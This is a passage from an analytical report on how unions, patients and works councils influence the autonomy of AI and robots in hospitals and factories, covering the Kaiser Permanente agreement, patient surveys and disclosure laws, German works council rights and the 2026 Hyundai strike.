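The agreement relies on Kaiser's more than 3,500 active "unit-based teams" for ideas from individual departments. In each team, frontline workers and managers from one department, often with a doctor, meet regularly to improve how the department works. The teams are to receive training in innovation, and a better database should let teams in different regions see each other's ideas. This is a sensible way to find uses for AI, because the people who do a job know which parts of it waste their time. But while the teams can suggest tools, the agreement gives them no power to limit the ones Kaiser has chosen.

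The negotiators also did not decide who would sort the suggestions. They considered Kaiser's regional partnership councils, but worried that these were already overloaded and differed too much from region to region. If each team sent in one idea a year, there would be nearly 70 a week to deal with.

### After national bargaining broke down

The negotiators settled the AI terms on 22 August 2025, but the parallel talks on pay failed. Alliance unions went on strike for five days in October, and staff in southern California and Hawaii struck again for about a month early in 2026. Kaiser then stopped bargaining nationally and settled with the local unions one by one. Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told employees on 16 April, in *Alliance union agreements ratified*, that union members had approved 52 contracts.

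The AI terms survived, but accounts differ on where they were placed. According to Kochan and colleagues, the parties attached them to every local agreement. OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that the AI commitment would go into a separate document called the Partnership Addendum.

Where the terms appear affects whether workers can enforce them. American labour law requires employers to bargain over "mandatory" subjects such as pay and working conditions, but lets either side decline to discuss "permissive" ones. The 2026 settlement put mandatory subjects in the local contracts, where OFNHP says members can file grievances over violations, and permissive subjects in the Addendum. If OFNHP is right about AI, the parties have treated workers' influence over it as a benefit of the partnership, with weaker protection than their right to a paid break.

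The AI terms could prove less permanent than the pay terms, which run until 2029. In Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a draft of the settlement for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, the Addendum containing the AI terms initially runs only until 31 December 2026. Talks about how to "reconstitute" the whole partnership are due to end the same day, unless both sides extend them. The Addendum would not lapse automatically. If the two sides don't agree on a new length for it, it lasts as long as the partnership agreement, so its future depends on those talks.

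The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August 2026 if the period began with Kaiser's announcement. In July, Kochan and colleagues still listed its launch as a next step, and neither side appears to have announced a meeting since. Kaiser's regions were also supposed to assign responsibility for the unit-based teams' new role by 1 April, two weeks before Kaiser announced the final ratifications.

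Kochan and colleagues commend both sides for honouring the AI terms through such a bitter dispute. A less generous explanation is that a body that can only make recommendations constrains an employer very little, so Kaiser had little reason to fight over it while resisting a larger pay rise. The agreement's value will become clearer when the task force advises against something Kaiser wants to do.

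### Contracts and disputes elsewhere

Other hospital unions have won AI terms as part of wider contracts. Nurses at 17 HCA Healthcare hospitals ratified contracts in 2024 that National Nurses United said would give them "a say" in how the hospitals introduce new technology (Awesome Capital, *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*, 2024). In February 2026 a union of more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a tentative deal after striking for more than a month. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal included safeguards on AI for the first time, along with raises of more than 12% over three years.

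On 15 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh voted 99% in favour of authorising a strike. Eleven days later they ratified a contract covering about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners. Goldstein (2026) reported in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* that the contract contains the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. In its statement, the employer welcomed the contract and mentioned pay and benefits, but not AI.

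These reports give the aims of the clauses but not their wording, so ranking the clauses would be rash. "A say" could mean anything from a right to make suggestions to a veto. The Allegheny terms are the most promising in subject matter because they cover staffing and judgement together. A nurse who is free to overrule the software needs time to notice that it is wrong. If a contract also stops a hospital from counting software towards its staffing ratio, managers have less reason to give the software more autonomy than it can handle.

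The same employer may accept a clause in one negotiation and reject it in another. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Kaiser agreed to AI wording requested by its therapists in southern California, then refused the same wording to its therapists in the north about a month later. The northern therapists feared that chat-based services would replace part of their work. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, one of the therapists, said Kaiser told them it had no such intention but would not put this in the contract, because it could not predict the future and needed flexibility. An employer can reasonably want flexibility when the technology changes every few months, but therapists can't rely much on a stated intention that Kaiser won't put in writing.

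Kaiser's largest conflict over AI is with the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United that was bargaining for 25,000 Kaiser nurses in 2026. The union's contract already requires Kaiser to notify it of new technology. The union says Kaiser sometimes gives no notice, so it asks members to report any new tool they encounter and is building its own list. Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of the AI systems it uses.

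Information gathered this way has sometimes been enough to change a decision. The Markup reported that the union stopped a pilot in which cameras would have replaced the nurses who sit beside confused patients. Nurses also petitioned against an AI tool that rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser ended tests of the tool in November 2024, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. Kaiser would not discuss the tool, so the petition may not have been the reason. Even so, a union with only a right to information and members willing to protest has more visible results so far than the Alliance has from its task force.

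The two approaches reflect different views of AI. Tech Policy Press describes National Nurses United as one of the earliest and most forceful union opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, although the union accepts that AI could help nurses. Its bill of rights says hands-on care "cannot and should not ever be automated", according to Healthcare Brew. The Alliance wants to help choose and design the tools. Partnership suits decisions with no obvious loser, such as how to cut paperwork. Confrontation seems to work better when a tool would eliminate a job or put pressure on a nurse's judgement, provided the union finds out in time.

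### Safety, jobs and the people outside the union

The bedside cameras show how arguments about safety and jobs can overlap. There is a good safety argument for keeping nurses at the bedside, because a nurse can take hold of a confused patient who tries to climb out of bed, while a camera can only help someone else notice. But the cameras would also have removed paid work, which gives a union a reason to oppose them even if they are safe. A hospital could separate the two concerns by keeping the nurses during a trial and comparing how many falls the nurses and the cameras each catch. If the union still objects after a good result and a guarantee of jobs, its safety argument looks weaker. The trial would also cast doubt on the managers' claim that the cameras were for patients if managers lost interest once it saved no wages.

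Existing job guarantees can make a union's safety concerns more credible. Kochan and colleagues found that the Alliance's negotiators spent little time on job security, because an earlier agreement already covered it, and talked more about surveillance, bad tools and professional judgement. But the guarantees did not remove every fear. *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described hundreds of Kaiser workers marching in Honolulu in August 2025, while the AI talks were still under way.

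Patients had no representatives of their own among the 34 negotiators. Both sides raised patients' concerns, including some Black communities' distrust of how hospitals use their data, which has good historical reasons. But patients could not refuse a compromise that suited the unions and Kaiser.

Patients can also be harmed when a union delays a tool. Kaiser's Advance Alert system analyses hospital patients' data every hour to help staff notice when someone is getting worse. Kaiser estimates that it saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media. If that figure is right, delaying a similar system by three months could lead to about 125 more deaths. A union would be entitled to question the company's own estimate, but a union that asks for time should have to say what it will check during the delay and when it will finish.

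Most American hospital workers have no union. Their employers can still ask for their views, and Kochan and colleagues think non-union hospitals could copy parts of the Kaiser agreement, but they doubt whether managers will listen to staff who have no collective power. Fear of a union may make managers a little more willing to listen. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?*, written for employers, warns that hospitals that ignore the issue may find unions organising their staff. But managers who consult workers for this reason can stop when the threat fades.

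Even where staff have a union, the duty to bargain covers working conditions, which an AI's autonomy level may hardly affect. LRI Online advises hospitals that AI could trigger this duty if it materially changes workload, scheduling or job classifications. A union could therefore demand talks about Susan's scheduling software even if its contract never mentions AI. It would probably find it harder to demand talks about an AI scribe that selects its drafted orders by default, because that setting barely changes anyone's hours or duties. A patient who receives an order the doctor did not read has more at stake in that setting than any employee.

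## How patients and their advocates take part

Patients can influence what AI may do in a hospital, either individually or together. A patient may learn that a hospital uses AI in her care, refuse it, or ask for a human or a second opinion. Patients also sit on committees and advisory councils, and their organisations lobby hospitals and lawmakers. Recent American laws have mostly strengthened individual rights, but hospitals make many important choices, such as how many nurses to put on a shift, for everyone at once.

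### What patients would accept

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, people could choose AI working alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 26% would let AI work alone when translating for a patient, 52% wanted a human review and 12% wanted no AI. For insurance claims, only 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% wanted no AI. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment.

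"Human review" could mean a careful reading or a quick glance, so a hospital can't use these answers to choose an autonomy level. Some people also see that review can defeat the purpose of using AI. A participant quoted in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, worried about unsupervised decisions but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?"

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, offered more levels to choose from. They surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question told patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, and then asked which arrangement they would prefer for a diagnosis:

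| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| AI and doctors together, with doctors deciding | 72.9% |
| AI and doctors together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and doctors together, with AI deciding | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Patients clearly preferred that a doctor make the final decision, but they were asked to assume that the doctor and the AI were equally accurate. That assumption may not hold for long, since the agent MIRA diagnosed more accurately than physicians in simulated evaluations. Patients might answer differently if they knew that giving a doctor the final say would add errors. In another question, 70% preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't, but they weren't told how much accuracy they would give up.

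The survey also dates from 2023, and American opinion may have cooled since. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). Busch and colleagues relied on volunteers who could fill in the form without help, which would have left out many of the sickest patients. Among respondents, 26% of those in very poor health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 50% of those in very good health. The results may therefore overstate how much autonomy the most exposed patients would accept.

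### Being told, and saying no

Since January 2026, healthcare providers in Texas who use AI in diagnosis or treatment have had to tell their patients, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. The notice must be in plain language and arrive by the date of treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. A patient may therefore get the notice on the morning of an appointment she has waited months for, when going elsewhere is hardest.

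California requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A patient who sees the disclaimer can therefore infer that probably nobody checked the message. Maine has gone beyond disclosure for mental health care. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law of April 2026 bars licensed professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions or to interact independently with patients, and also requires patients' consent.

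These states are still exceptions. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 29 of them became law across 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). No single federal law requires doctors to disclose every use of AI.

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of respondents to the same June survey thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI use. The Pew Research Center (2026) also asked roughly half the sample which uses a provider should mention. Of these respondents, 81% wanted to know about AI that makes a diagnosis, 64% about AI used for prescription refills and 56% about AI used for scheduling.

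Few patients seem to know what is happening now. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were unsure. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, contrasts this with a survey by the American Medical Association in which 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices. (That figure includes 9% who weren't sure which uses their practice had adopted.)

Disclosure gives patients only a right to information, but 63% would like more say over whether providers use AI in their care. Another 21% are comfortable with the say they have. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that courts should treat AI's part in a diagnosis as a fact that patients are entitled to know, much as they treat the substitution of one surgeon for another. It does not propose a veto or a right to care without AI. This makes the proposal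 easier for hospitals to accept, but a patient who objects after being told may have no choice but to leave.

Letting patients refuse AI works well when staff can easily do the task without it for one person. A doctor can switch off an AI scribe and type the notes, and in Utah's pilot a person can review a renewal on request. If one in ten patients asked for a pharmacist's check at the hypothetical hospital with 20,000 prescription renewals a year, the checks would take about 67 hours a year. The hospital could manage this as long as it still employed enough pharmacists.

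Refusing can also make a patient's care worse. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* warns of gaps in treatment quality for patients who withhold their data. A second doctor who consults the same software may repeat its mistake, so a second opinion should come from someone who has not yet seen the software's answer.

### Systems that one patient cannot refuse

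Suppose software recommends four nurses instead of five for a ward of 28 patients, so that each nurse looks after seven patients instead of five or six. A patient who objects to the software still shares the same four nurses. If the hospital removes her record from the calculation, the software counts 27 patients and may recommend even fewer staff, which could leave everyone on the ward, including her, slightly worse off.

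Bed allocation creates a similar problem. If five patients need one intensive-care bed and one refuses to be ranked by software, staff must assess her themselves and then compare her with four patients who have scores. Their decision also affects those four, who never agreed to her refusal.

| System | If one patient refuses | What patients could influence together |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe that drafts orders | The doctor writes the notes and orders | Whether drafted orders start selected |
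| Prescription renewals | A pharmacist checks her renewals | Which drugs always need a pharmacist's check |
| Staffing software | The same nurses look after her | A minimum number of nurses, whatever the software recommends |
| Bed allocation | Staff compare her by hand with patients who have scores | Which facts may affect the ranking, and who can overrule it |

Disclosure rules may not cover these systems either. Texas requires notice of AI used in a healthcare service or treatment, but a hospital could argue that a staffing forecast is neither. A California law, in force from January 2027, requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law covers AI that aids clinical decisions about the timing of care. Bed allocation might count as such a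 decision, but appointment booking generally does not. Even where the law applies, it gives patients no right to refuse the use of AI.

### Committee seats, councils and lobbying

A patient and family advisory council, like those CommonSpirit consults, is a standing group that comments on a hospital's plans and is usually made up of volunteers. A patient who sits on the governance committee can ask questions while members are deciding, and may have a vote.

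Professional bodies increasingly recommend giving patients seats on the groups that oversee AI. The National Academy of Medicine's AI code of conduct calls for patient representatives on oversight teams, according to *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, recommends including patients on each hospital's AI committee. Neither recommendation is binding, and there appears to be no published count of the hospitals that follow them. The CHIME survey reports the share of committees that include ethics staff and IT chiefs, but apparently not the share that include patients.

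There is little evidence of what patient members have changed. Patients at Stanford have been reviewing hospital AI tools, according to Yesil (2026) in *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools*. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, which studied a health system whose AI governance had no formal role for patients, separates helping to design a tool from helping to oversee it in use. Most guidance covers design. Oversight by patients works only if a body has the authority and duty to act on what they report.

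Hospitals have more experience with patients on other committees. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, which covers a university hospital in Québec, lists conditions that earlier studies found necessary for patients to have real influence, including a clear role, access to information and decision-making authority. For AI, access to information would mean seeing the test results and correction logs as well as the vendor's presentation. Authority could be as narrow as the time-limited veto suggested for the prescription example.

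Outside the hospital, organisations publish demands on patients' behalf. The bill of rights from National Nurses United would require opt-in consent before anyone uses AI to diagnose or treat a patient, guarantee a right to a second opinion, and give patients and their advocates access to the research behind AI recommendations. It would also make developers and hospitals prove that a tool is safe. These demands go well beyond current American law. If lobbying made them state law, they would bind every hospital in the state, which no advisory council can do. But they come from a nurses' union, which has its own interest in how much work AI takes over.

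### Should advocates decide?

Patients who volunteer for committees may differ from those they represent. Committees that meet during working hours probably attract people with education, money and free time, who tend to be more relaxed about AI. Yam and colleagues found that 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026), which breaks down the same survey, reports that 41% of people with postgraduate degrees were comfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, compared with 30% of all adults. An unrepresentative committee could approve too much just as easily as it could block everything, as managers may fear.

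If a committee's patient members are unrepresentative, that is a reason to recruit better, since a committee with no patients is hardly more representative. A hospital could reserve places for people at unusual risk, such as the kidney patients in the prescription example, or recruit a panel that mirrors its patients, as citizens' juries like Ireland's on health AI try to do. It could also compare its council's views with a survey of patients on the wards.

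Time is a harder problem. CommonSpirit's committee has faced about three new tools at each fortnightly meeting. A patient member who spent two hours reading about each tool would read for roughly 156 hours a year, on top of attending meetings. Hospitals can pay patient members and send them only the proposals that change the number or kind of human approvals. Members would then have time to properly examine the tools that matter most to patients.

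Money can also compromise an advocate. Many patient organisations accept funding from drug and device companies, and AI vendors have similar reasons to offer it. Requiring advocates to declare such funding and abstain from votes on the funder's products would deal with the obvious cases. Doctors with ties to vendors should follow the same rule. A hospital that chooses the council's members can also pick agreeable ones. Letting outside patient groups nominate some members would reduce this risk, though it might bring back the funding problem.

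These weaknesses make advocates poorly suited to running a hospital's whole AI programme. They matter much less for a limited veto, because the patients using it would only need to understand one proposed change and explain their objection.

### Where patients and staff disagree

Patients and nurses both have reason to want enough staff and time to question the software, but they may want different settings. Busch and colleagues asked patients to choose between kinds of diagnostic error. About 47% preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, while 36% preferred one that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. If a hospital applied the more popular preference to ward alerts, nurses would have to answer the false alarms. Patients would eventually suffer too if nurses got so used to false alarms that they responded slowly to real ones. The two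 groups should therefore review the number of alerts per shift together before either asks for a more sensitive setting.

Waiting times divide them more sharply. In *Perceptions and insights*, a study of AI-assisted psychiatric triage at an outpatient hospital, one participant had no problem with AI if it helped patients reach care faster. Another had been unable to see a psychiatrist through a family doctor. For people in that position, a union's insistence on in-person care could mean a longer wait for any care. But patients will not always trade human oversight for speed. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis*, a systematic review, found that human involvement was the most consistent influence on acceptance, while the effect of waiting times and cost varied with the context.

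Staff opinion also influences what patients say they want. Focus group members in *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* said they would be less willing to accept AI if their doctors opposed it. This is sensible, since doctors see more of the software's mistakes, but it means patients' support for a staff position is not fully independent evidence for it.

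Patients also disagree with one another. An inpatient gains from another nurse on the ward, while someone on the waiting list may gain more if the hospital spends the money on appointments. An advisory council recruited only from inpatients would hear the case for the extra nurse much more often, so a hospital that wants advice on this choice should recruit from its waiting list too.

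## How factories decide: works councils, unions and strikes

Factory managers and the integrator that installs a robot usually decide together what it may do. Suppose a plant with 300 employees wants a mobile robot to carry parts to its assembly stations. The production manager picks this task because it takes up several people's time on every shift. The integrator assesses the risks, as machine-safety standards require, and programs the robot's routes, its speed and the distance at which it stops for a person. The assembly workers hear about the robot at a briefing, where somebody shows them the stop button.

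These settings include a decision about autonomy. The robot could wait outside each station until a worker presses a button, which would make her an approver. It could drive in by itself while she watches as an observer. It could also choose the order of deliveries and so set the pace of her work. The integrator may be able to make all of these safe enough, leaving the choice to a manager who has good reason to avoid keeping the robot waiting. Neither the integrator nor the manager needs the workers' agreement, even though the workers may know that people tend to back out of station 4 with their arms full.

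In Germany, employees in any plant with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives that council rights at each stage of a project to introduce AI in the plant.

### The German procedure

Section 90 of the Act applies first. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist for employers, managers must give the council early and comprehensive information about a planned AI system, its purpose and its effects on employees. They must do this before they finalise their decisions, which is roughly what Kaiser's unions wanted and its managers resisted. They must also consult the council about the effects before the roll-out. If managers tell the council too little, it can go to a labour court. However, managers can still buy the system after hearing the council's objections.

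Section 80 lets the council bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Under the Act, an expert has counted as necessary since 2021 whenever a council has to assess AI, so managers cannot argue that the council doesn't need one. Councils do need the help. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for heads of human resources, admits that councils depend on what the employer chooses to disclose, and that the employer may not know how a vendor's product works.

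Section 87 requires the works council's consent before an employer uses any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Brenscheidt explains that the Federal Labour Court interprets this broadly, so the rule applies even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone. It almost certainly covers the parts robot, because the robot's delivery log would show how quickly each worker empties a box. The council must also agree to rules of conduct, such as requiring workers to clear the lane for the robot, and to health and safety measures where the law leaves the employer a choice.

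If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair breaks any tie. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The board's decision is binding. In the meantime, the council can ask a court to stop the roll-out. Covington warns that a court may also find that employees never had to follow instructions based on a system the council had not accepted. German works councils may not call strikes, so conciliation is their main way to put pressure on an employer.

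Large job losses fall under different rules. When a project would substantially change how the plant operates, the employer must negotiate with the council over whether and how to carry it out. The council cannot force an agreement on the project itself, but it can enforce a "social plan" that compensates workers who lose out.

### A right that attaches to monitoring

None of these rights depends directly on how much the robot may do without asking a person. The table applies them to possible changes in the example. The Act does not mention such robots, so some of the answers are uncertain.

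| Change | Does the robot become more autonomous? | What the council can probably do |
|---|---|---|
| It starts recording how long each worker takes to unload it | No | Refuse consent |
| It enters stations without waiting for the button | Yes | Insist on agreeing the safety measures; otherwise only advise |
| It chooses the order of deliveries but keeps no data on individuals | Yes | Advise, unless it can show that the new pace affects health |
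| Workers must follow its signals about where to stand | Slightly | Refuse consent to the rule of conduct |

The Act therefore protects workers better from a robot that watches them than from one that makes decisions around them. This reflects its age. Brenscheidt describes section 87 as a law from before the internet, when few factory machines made decisions. If the manufacturer removed the cameras and logs that can identify people, workers would gain privacy, but their council would lose its clearest legal ground for refusing the robot.

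In practice, works councils have more influence over autonomy than their formal powers suggest, because most AI systems record enough about people to need the council's consent. A council can offer that consent in exchange for limits on autonomy. A manager who wants a robot running by spring may accept a button that workers press to let it in, if that gets the data rules signed. This bargaining works less well if the dispute reaches the conciliation board, which can impose terms only on subjects where the Act requires agreement. The council has a stronger argument there on safety, if it can show how people get hurt when the robot enters unasked.

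### What goes into an AI works agreement

When the two sides agree, they sign a works agreement, a contract that applies directly to the plant's workers. The employer usually needs months to get out of it. Brenscheidt advises employers to define what it covers by type of use, such as decision support or automation, because they will probably replace any named product within 18 months. This is good advice for workers too, because an agreement that covers "machines that enter a work station without a worker's approval" will still apply when the plant buys a different robot.

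Brenscheidt also recommends separating material changes, which the two sides must renegotiate, from smaller updates, for which the employer only has to notify the council and give it time for review. Most of the bargaining about autonomy will be over which changes count as material. For the parts robot, material changes should include any that remove a person's approval, raise the speed or open a new area of the floor, while a correction to its battery gauge could count as a smaller update. Brenscheidt says performance data are often the council's deepest concern. An agreement can state what data the employer may collect, how long it may keep them, and that it may not use them to judge individuals.

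The guide calls a promise that "a human reviews every decision" unworkable, and adds that the council knows this. It recommends that the agreement instead list the decisions that need a person, with reasons. In one example, a manager who accepts an AI's performance rating unchanged has to explain why in writing. Employers more often expect an explanation from someone who departs from the software, as some nurses at Kaiser say they have found. Requiring reasons for acceptance makes careless approval slightly more work than careful approval, but it would be impractical for something that happens 400 times a day, such as a robot entering a station.

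An agreement can also introduce a robot in stages, with the council's consent needed to move from one to the next:

1. Demonstration. The robot runs in an empty area while the people who would work beside it watch and ask questions.
2. Trial. It serves a few stations staffed by volunteers, and waits for the button each time.
3. Pilot. It serves one whole line on every shift, including nights, and may enter by itself while somebody can stop it.
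4. Roll-out. It serves the rest of the plant at whatever level the pilot has justified.

BMW already takes its humanoid robot through stages much like these in Leipzig. An agreement would add a condition for leaving each stage, written down before the stage begins. If the robot entered stations 2,000 times in the trial without touching anyone, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, for the chance of contact per entry. At 400 entries a day, that could still mean three unwanted contacts in a five-day week. The council might accept this for a slow robot with a foam bumper but refuse it for one carrying sheet metal.

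Staging can work against workers because the company spends more money at each stage, which makes a refusal harder to defend. A council that waits until the pilot to raise its main objection will probably find the production schedule already built around the robot. It does better to settle the conditions at the demonstration, when either side can still withdraw easily.

Large companies may prefer to negotiate all this once. Brenscheidt recommends a master agreement for the whole group or country, with an addendum for each system, and a single negotiating team so that the council cannot hold every department to the most generous terms any of them has offered. That would save a lot of time, but unless the plant negotiates the addendum, it would also move the bargaining further from the people who know about station 4.

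### What happened when plants with councils bought robots

Employers often fear that a works council with a veto will keep robots out. The best evidence comes from *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, in which Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied German plants that first installed robots between 2015 and 2018. They linked a survey of about 15,000 establishments to social-security records, which let them follow workers who left.

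The study paired each production worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker in a plant that had never used them. Both had the same sex, type of contract, broad occupation and industry, had similar pay and experience, and worked in plants of similar size. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The matched sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants. The study measured how robots changed workers' prospects in plants with councils and in plants without, then subtracted one result from the other. This removes the advantages that plants with councils have all the time, such as higher pay.

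In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs there if the plant adopted robots than their counterparts in plants without robots. This is a large difference, since on average only 12% of production workers had left their plant after three years. In plants without a council, robots did not make workers more likely to keep their jobs, and the share of workers with any job fell by about 1 point. The fall was largest among workers aged 55 to 60, at about 3 points, probably because they found it harder than younger colleagues to get another job. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and those in routine manual jobs by around 3.5%, mainly by preventing cuts.

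Plants with works councils bought about as many robots as plants without them, but they bought better ones, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. Their share of workers in training was also higher, normally by about 5 percentage points and by about 15 around the time the robots arrived. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a company that has to bear some of the cost of displacing workers will pass over robots that barely pay for themselves and look for ones that clearly do.

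Where labour was scarce and workers would have been hard to replace, plants kept them at similar rates with or without a works council. Councils therefore seem to add the most protection where managers could easily do without the workers.

It is less certain that the councils caused these differences. Employees must choose to set up a council, and those who do may work in plants that differ in ways the survey does not record. The matching and several further checks reduce this problem but cannot rule out, for example, that plants with councils adopt robots as part of better-planned expansions. The sample also includes only people who had worked at the plant for at least two years, so it leaves out anyone the plant might have hired had it not bought the robots.

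The study's larger limitation for autonomy levels is that it has no data on injuries, how close the robots came to people, or whether anyone had to approve their movements. It measures jobs, pay and productivity. Most industrial robots of that period repeated a fixed task. The results are good evidence that a council's veto doesn't stop automation, but they don't show whether councils get safer settings.

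### The dispute at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea tried to negotiate a right of consent over robots. The company's parent group owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and in January 2026 it announced plans to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028. The union responded that no robot could enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management (The Korea Times, 2026). Hyundai said that robots would mainly take over repetitive and dangerous tasks.

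Hyundai had set no date for bringing the Atlas robot to its Korean plants. According to Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), the union wanted a formal right to negotiate before any deployment, with guarantees on jobs, pay and transfers, but not a permanent ban. It also wanted fixed monthly salaries for some workers, because their income depends on overtime, which robots could cut even without replacing anyone.

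Pay talks at Hyundai began on 6 May, and this time the union's demands included guaranteed employment and working conditions in relation to AI. On 24 June more than 86% of the union's members voted for a strike, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. But by 6 July, a week before the first walkout, the two sides were nearing a special pact under which Hyundai would consult the union on AI, batteries and the running of its electric-car plants, according to Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026).

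The strikes started on 13 July, when each shift stopped work two hours early. They continued on and off until 21 August, when the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Four days later, negotiators reached a tentative deal. By then each member had struck for 60 hours, and because the plants run two shifts, the lines had stopped for 120 hours. Industry sources estimated lost output at 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

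The same article puts the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion), whereas *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts them at more than 1 trillion won. The higher figure fits the estimate of lost vehicles better, because it implies an average price of about 42 million won ($30,000) per vehicle, while the lower one implies about $13,000. Both figures measure sales rather than profit, and Hyundai can make up some of the lost production later.

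Members approved the deal on 31 August. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reported 19,183 votes in favour out of 31,166 cast, or 61.55%, and a total membership of 39,638. About 48% of all members therefore voted for the deal. (The Korea Times article on the tentative deal gives the union 400,000 members, evidently a slip for 40,000.)

*현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) gives the fullest published description of the terms on robots. The two sides agreed that technologies such as robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) are essential to Hyundai's competitiveness. They will share progress on new technology and work together on productivity and on improving the company's systems. Neither the article nor the company's own summary mentions a veto.

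| Subject | What the union asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | No robot without an agreement | Information on progress, and a joint response to changes in the industry |
| Jobs | Guaranteed employment in relation to AI | 500 new technical workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Base pay | 149,600 won more a month | 100,000 won more a month |
| Retirement | At 65 instead of 60 | At 65 if the law changes |

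On robots, the union moved from demanding consent to accepting information and perhaps consultation, depending on how the vague phrase "responding jointly" is interpreted. It also conceded in writing that Hyundai needs the technology. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe the deal as trading the pace of factory automation against job security. If so, the union got little security in return. The 500 recruits equal about 1.3% of its membership, and the workforce will still shrink if more than 500 people retire. The World Socialist Web Site opposes both the union's leaders and the company, but its *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) fairly compares the 500 recruits with the nearly 10,000 jobs it says Hyundai has cut in the past decade.

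The 60 hours of strikes were mostly about money, and they had a visible effect on pay. In mid-July Hyundai was offering 89,000 won more a month and a bonus of 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won. It finally paid 100,000 won more a month and a bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won. The strikes probably had less effect on the wording about robots, since the two sides were close to a pact on consultation before the strikes began. Hyundai's sister company Kia also reached a tentative deal on 25 August that promised a joint response to industrial change, though its union had not gone on strike.

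A union that bargains over everything at once can trade one demand for another, and its members may reasonably prefer a bonus this year to a veto over a robot that has no set arrival date. A German works council cannot permanently bargain away its section 87 right, because the right comes from a statute. But that right would not have given Hyundai's workers what they asked for in January either, because it does not cover whether the company may use robots.

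### Delay, coverage and production abroad

A consent right suits a factory better than a hospital in one respect, because most people within a robot's reach are employees represented by a council or union. It still has considerable drawbacks.

The most obvious drawback is delay. Covington warns that conciliation often holds up AI projects substantially, and a vendor may release several versions of its software while the board is meeting. Delay also hurts workers if the robot would have spared them from carrying heavy parts. Autonomy levels can limit the damage, because a plant rarely has to choose between a fully independent robot and none. It could run the parts robot with the button while the board considers whether to let it enter stations by itself. Workers could stop carrying the parts immediately, and managers would still have a reason to settle.

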